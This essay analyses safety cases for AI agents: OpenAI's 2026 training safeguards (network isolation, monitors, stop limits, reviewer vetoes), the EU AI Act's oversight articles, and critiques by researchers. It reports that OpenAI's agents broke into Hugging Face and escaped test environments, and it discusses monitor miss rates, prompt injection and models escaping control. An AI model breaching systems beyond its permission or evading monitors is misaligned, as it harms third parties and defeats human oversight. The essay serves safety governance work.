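OpenAI has described its safeguards in two documents since its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) covers research, use by OpenAI's own staff and public release.

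A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists the September measures, which OpenAI was still putting into practice. A Japanese one, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three of the November measures. They can be sorted as follows:

| Measure | Kind of property | What still needs an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs have no internet connection (November) | Design-enforced | Finding every indirect route, such as a shared internal service |
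| Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet (November) | Conditional | The monitor's miss rate |
| Model output stops within 35 seconds of an order (November) | Design-enforced after the order, judgement-dependent before it | Recognising when to give the order |
| Training pauses if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time (September) | Design-enforced | What happens after somebody acknowledges it |
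| Records of agents' activity are tamper-proof (September) | Design-enforced | Showing that the records are complete |
| Checks on training data and scoring reduce misaligned behaviour (September) | Conditional | Evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations |
| A second team member writes a report on gaps in the safety case (September) | Judgement-dependent | The writer's time, knowledge and independence |
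| Each senior reviewer can veto a run (September) | Judgement-dependent | How often reviewers catch a serious flaw |

The kinds in the table apply to narrow properties. "A run pauses unless somebody acknowledges the alert" is design-enforced, but an engineer who misreads an alert and acknowledges it prevents the pause. "Dangerous behaviour stops quickly" therefore depends on that engineer and on the monitor that raised the alert. According to 卜, OpenAI wants monitors that catch nearly all *known* types of misaligned behaviour, so somebody would also have to be responsible for the unknown types.

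The 35-second limit has a similar gap, because it starts only when somebody gives the order to stop. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff took much longer than 35 seconds to realise that their own agents were responsible. Even within the limit, if 1,200 agents each make a tool call every two seconds, they can make about 21,000 calls before they stop.

The reviewers with a veto include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They resemble three safeguards in a row, since a flawed run goes ahead only if all of them miss or accept the flaw. But they all read the same safety case, so an omission in it could cause a common-cause failure by misleading them all. The report on gaps should help, because its writer has to assess the risk independently and the training team has to respond. A developer could measure the report's value by planting errors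 in old safety cases and counting how many the writers of such reports find.

At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of a training run is responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance review takes this into account. This is better than leaving everything to "the team", but it is still unclear who maintains the monitor's miss rate or checks the shared services. A leader without the time or knowledge to check a long safety case could also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

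The safety cases go to internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's safety and security committee, and auditors must have enough access to verify them. The public is supposed to get the findings of investigations into serious incidents. An outsider might therefore never see the list of assumptions, even if OpenAI kept a good one. The measures in the table also concern how OpenAI develops and handles its own models, so a company that builds a payment agent on one of those models would learn little from the table about what its own agent guarantees.

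### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act require something closer to a statement of guarantees. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruiting staff, assessing people's credit and running critical infrastructure. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to give deployers instructions for use that explain the system's purpose and the limits of its performance. The instructions must state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. They must also cover maintenance, human oversight arrangements, changes the provider has planned, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

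Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

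The division between built-in measures and measures for the deployer resembles the two lists of objectives in Common Criteria. A careful provider could use this division to separate properties enforced by design from those that depend on judgement. But neither article requires the provider to label each property by kind, or to measure how often overseers catch a problem. The instructions for a recruitment agent might require a recruiter to review every rejection, but the deployer would still not know what share of the unfair ones recruiters catch.

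These articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the latest version of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

Other rules already lead developers to publish documents about their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models under California's frontier AI transparency law and general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act. It mostly concerns models that OpenAI has released, and it deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, which do not include the loss of €10,000 through a fake supplier.

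### How good are the explanations?

Nobody seems to have asked developers systematically why they don't publish statements of guarantees, so every explanation is partly a guess. The table separates evidence that an obstacle exists from evidence that it keeps statements rare. "Documented" means a source records the point directly, "inferred" means the point follows from recorded facts with some reasoning, and "conjectural" means it is plausible but has little evidence.

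| Proposed explanation | Does the obstacle exist? | Does it keep statements rare? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and system boundaries are hard to define | Documented | Inferred |
| Components belong to several firms and change | Documented | Inferred |
| Release schedules leave too little time | Documented for security and safety work at OpenAI | Inferred |
| Admitting limits loses customers or invites lawsuits | Conjectural | Conjectural |
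| Published limits help attackers | Inferred | Conjectural |
| No common format is required | Documented | Inferred, with the best support |
| Work on safety cases starts too late | Documented in research on frontier AI | Inferred |

### Boundaries, harms and suppliers

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, argues that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI. In that community's methods, an engineer first draws a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts that the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, the safety argument will miss some of the risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to deal with risks they can't control.

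The payment agent has a fairly clear boundary because the company knows which services it can use. A boundary is much harder to draw around a general agent that can install software, open accounts and write its own tools, since it can add components while it works. Long also points out that safety engineers usually focus on harm from intended use, not from attacks. Separating the two works poorly for agents that read strangers' emails, because a prompt injection can reach the agent while the user is using it exactly as the developer intended.

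Definitions of harm also vary. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss an influential proposal for frontier safety cases that covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a developer's mistake in giving a system the wrong goal counts as a hazard only if it could cause that much damage. If so, the payment agent has no hazards, and a safety case using that definition would be of no use to the company.

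These difficulties better explain why general agents lack complete safety cases than why they lack any statement at all. A developer who cannot define every harm can still list which files a sandbox hides and what the sandbox assumes about the operating system. seL4's developers publish such a list even though they know one of its assumptions is false. The index includes only general-purpose agents, which may also make these difficulties seem a more important explanation than they are.

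The AI Agent Index found that most developers build agents on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models and add their own software, which their customers then configure. It concludes that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require model developers, model hosts, deployers and users to each secure the systems they control.

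That would be a sensible start, but some failures come from how the parties' systems interact. If a model update makes the payment agent worse at matching invoices, payments will go to the wrong firms even if the provider and the company have each secured their own system. Somebody has to be responsible for how the two systems work together.

Having several suppliers can't fully explain why explicit statements are uncommon, because car makers also have several suppliers, and those suppliers still pass on their assumptions. The pace of change may matter more, since a chip keeps its design after it leaves the factory, while the model behind an agent may change several times a year. A statement about the agent therefore needs the expiry dates and retesting triggers described earlier, and a developer who expects to rewrite it every few months may not write one at all. But this applies much less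 to entries enforced by design, such as the payment agent's cap.

### Cost, liability and secrecy

There is direct evidence that release schedules have competed with safety work at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns with executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. The executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has since left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argues that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

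Neither account is about statements of guarantees, but finding and testing assumptions takes time from the same people, and a company that sets aside a security warning to meet a deadline would probably set aside a list of assumptions too. Both accounts come from one company, so they are limited evidence about the other developers in the index, many of which sell business software on quite different schedules.

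The idea that admitting limits loses sales or invites lawsuits is more speculative. A salesperson would prefer "layered safeguards" to "the classifier misses one fraud in ten", particularly if competitors publish no figure. In a lawsuit, a published list of assumptions could show that the developer knew about a weakness, but it could also help the developer by showing that the customer had accepted responsibility for a condition and failed to meet it. In its opinion piece, exida criticizes car-part suppliers for using their safety manuals this way. Stripe tells customers that spending can exceed its limits, and presumably considers that safer than letting them find out for themselves. Legal risk could therefore encourage or discourage disclosure, and there seems to be no study of which effect is larger for AI agents.

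The case for secrecy is stronger for some entries than for others. If the payment company announced that its fraud classifier misses invoices in a certain format, criminals would use that format. Publishing the exact cap would help them keep each theft below it, but would not help them get past it. Publishing that "the bank accepts orders only from the payment service" would help attackers very little, because any competent attacker would look for a second key anyway. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design.

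Under Common Criteria, developers can publish a shortened security target that leaves out confidential details, while evaluators see the full version. An agent's developer could similarly publish each property, its kind and who answers for it, but share examples of successful attacks only with customers and auditors. The risk from attackers therefore justifies shortening a statement, but not withholding it entirely. It is not known whether developers have withheld statements because of that risk.

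### No required format and a late start

Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at York, describe a lack of industry standards as one of the main difficulties for frontier safety cases. In other industries, engineers can derive specific safety requirements from the obligations in standards and regulations. Car makers have ISO 26262, and British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. Developers of frontier AI mostly have voluntary commitments, although legislators and researchers are working on alternatives.

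This is probably the best-supported explanation, because the car industry provides a before-and-after comparison. Chip makers complained when they were first expected to list their assumptions under ISO 26262, and most now do so routinely. Their products were complex and their supply chains were long both before and after the change, so those obstacles alone did not prevent them from writing the lists. The comparison is imperfect because chip makers had only a few large customers, who could insist on the lists. A person who subscribes to a browser agent has no such power, although a bank that buys 10,000 licences might.

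*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. A shared format would also make omissions easier to see. If every developer had to fill in a "responsible party" field, an empty field would be obvious, whereas a reader of a long technical report may not notice that the responsible party is missing.

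The timing of safety cases could also matter. Feakins and colleagues find that proposals for frontier AI mostly treat a safety case as an argument for releasing a finished model. One influential framework covers only a "deployment window", and another proposal would give pretraining a separate case. In older industries, work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

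Assumptions are harder to recover when work on the safety case starts late. When the payment service's programmer decides that it will take account numbers from the register, the programmer can write down "this assumes the register is correct" and ask the head of accounts to accept responsibility for that assumption in a minute. A year later, the programmer may have left, and whoever writes the safety case has to find the assumption by reading the code. Some design choices will also be too expensive to change by then. If nobody asked early on whether the service could have sole control of a dedicated account, the company may have a conditional property where it could have had a design-enforced one.

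Feakins and colleagues support their account of the literature with specific examples, but the link to what companies publish is an inference. Even companies that started early might not write a statement of guarantees. OpenAI's September guidelines also move away from the pattern that Feakins and colleagues criticise, since the guidelines call for safety documentation before training continues and a plan to pause runs if a new problem undermines the safety argument.

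### Do safety cases become paperwork?

Some of the strongest criticism of safety cases comes from people who have studied them or who want AI companies to be more cautious. If these critics are right, a company may lose little by never writing one.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the safety case, which contractors and officials had prepared between 2001 and 2005, should have revealed the danger. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The customer accepted the main contractor's work even though about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% were "unclassified".

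Assurance researchers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should result from continuous risk management. Engineers identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record this in a hazard log. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The process continues while the system is in use, so the safety case can't simply confirm a decision that somebody has already made.

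This is a good description of how to write a safety case, but it does not show that people will follow it under pressure. The Nimrod project also had a hazard log, yet the contractor left hazards open and the customer still signed. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", partly to make people look for danger instead of confirming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

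Entries that can be tested are harder to reduce to paperwork. "The day's orders never exceed €10,000" becomes visibly false as soon as they do, whatever anyone has signed. Testers can check a manager's catch rate by planting fakes. But "the administrators are competent" can stay in a file for years without anybody learning whether it is true. A regulator who wanted to avoid another Nimrod could therefore start by asking how each entry is tested and what would show that it had failed, and then read the rest of the argument.

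### Do they bias their authors?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects", because researchers would get used to arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence about risk, including evidence of danger. A researcher who has to complete a safety case has a reason to stop looking for evidence once the argument seems good enough.

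Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They see Greenblatt's objection as a version of their own complaint about safety cases that start just before release. This narrows the disagreement, since both sides want early evidence about danger, but the question of bias remains open. An engineer can collect evidence for years and still read it too favourably. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying, for example, were evidence of a sort, but they made the reviewers less careful.

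OpenAI's report on gaps in the safety case is one attempt to address this by giving a second person the task of finding what the first overlooked. Researchers could test both this measure and Greenblatt's claim by giving teams the same agent with ten hidden flaws. Some teams would write a safety case, others would write one with a separate critic, and the rest would write a plain report on the risks. The researchers would then count the flaws each group found. No such experiment seems to exist for AI agents, so Greenblatt's concern remains plausible but untested.

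A statement of guarantees may be less prone to this bias than a full safety case, because it does not have to conclude that the system is acceptable. The payment company's statement would be just as complete if it recorded that the manager catches only 14% of fakes. But the pressure to present a good figure would return if the company's board had already decided to use the agent only if the statement looked good.

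### Could they make unsafe deployment look legitimate?

The most recent objection concerns using safety cases to control the pace of AI development. Under this policy, a company would have to argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were unconvinced, the company would have to stop development until it addressed their concerns.

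Westover (2026) opposes this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Westover argues that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, because somebody could steal it or the methods for building it. Westover also argues that waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous is risky, because the company may not be able to stop in time.

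The other part concerns the safety cases themselves. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, the cases would be complicated and controversial, and there would be great pressure to continue. Companies would probably carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover would prefer direct limits, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment.

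Feakins and colleagues wrote before Westover, but their argument partly answers the objection. A safety case that covers a system's whole life would include theft during development, and OpenAI's September guidelines apply before deployment too. Feakins and colleagues also reject the idea that testing can stop once a developer has presented one convincing argument, because engineers in older industries keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service.

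They respond less convincingly to the claim that no compelling safety case is possible. They acknowledge that mathematical methods will probably struggle with general-purpose models, and that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer proceed if the expense and effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works reasonably well when engineers can estimate the risk and society broadly agrees on what is tolerable. Neither condition holds for a model that might escape human control, and the company that decides what is practicable also profits from proceeding. Their example safety case, which covers weapons-related capabilities and deceptive models, is illustrative and does not assess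 a real system.

Westover's objection is therefore strong for the most dangerous models, at least for now. It is much weaker against a safety case for an agent when simple mechanisms limit its possible losses. An auditor needs no new science to check whether a bank will refuse an overdraft on a dedicated account, and the check does not depend on what the model intends. But a payment company could still misuse the result by advertising its agent as "independently audited for safety" when the auditor had checked only the account. Customers might then assume that the auditor had also tested the classifier and the manager.
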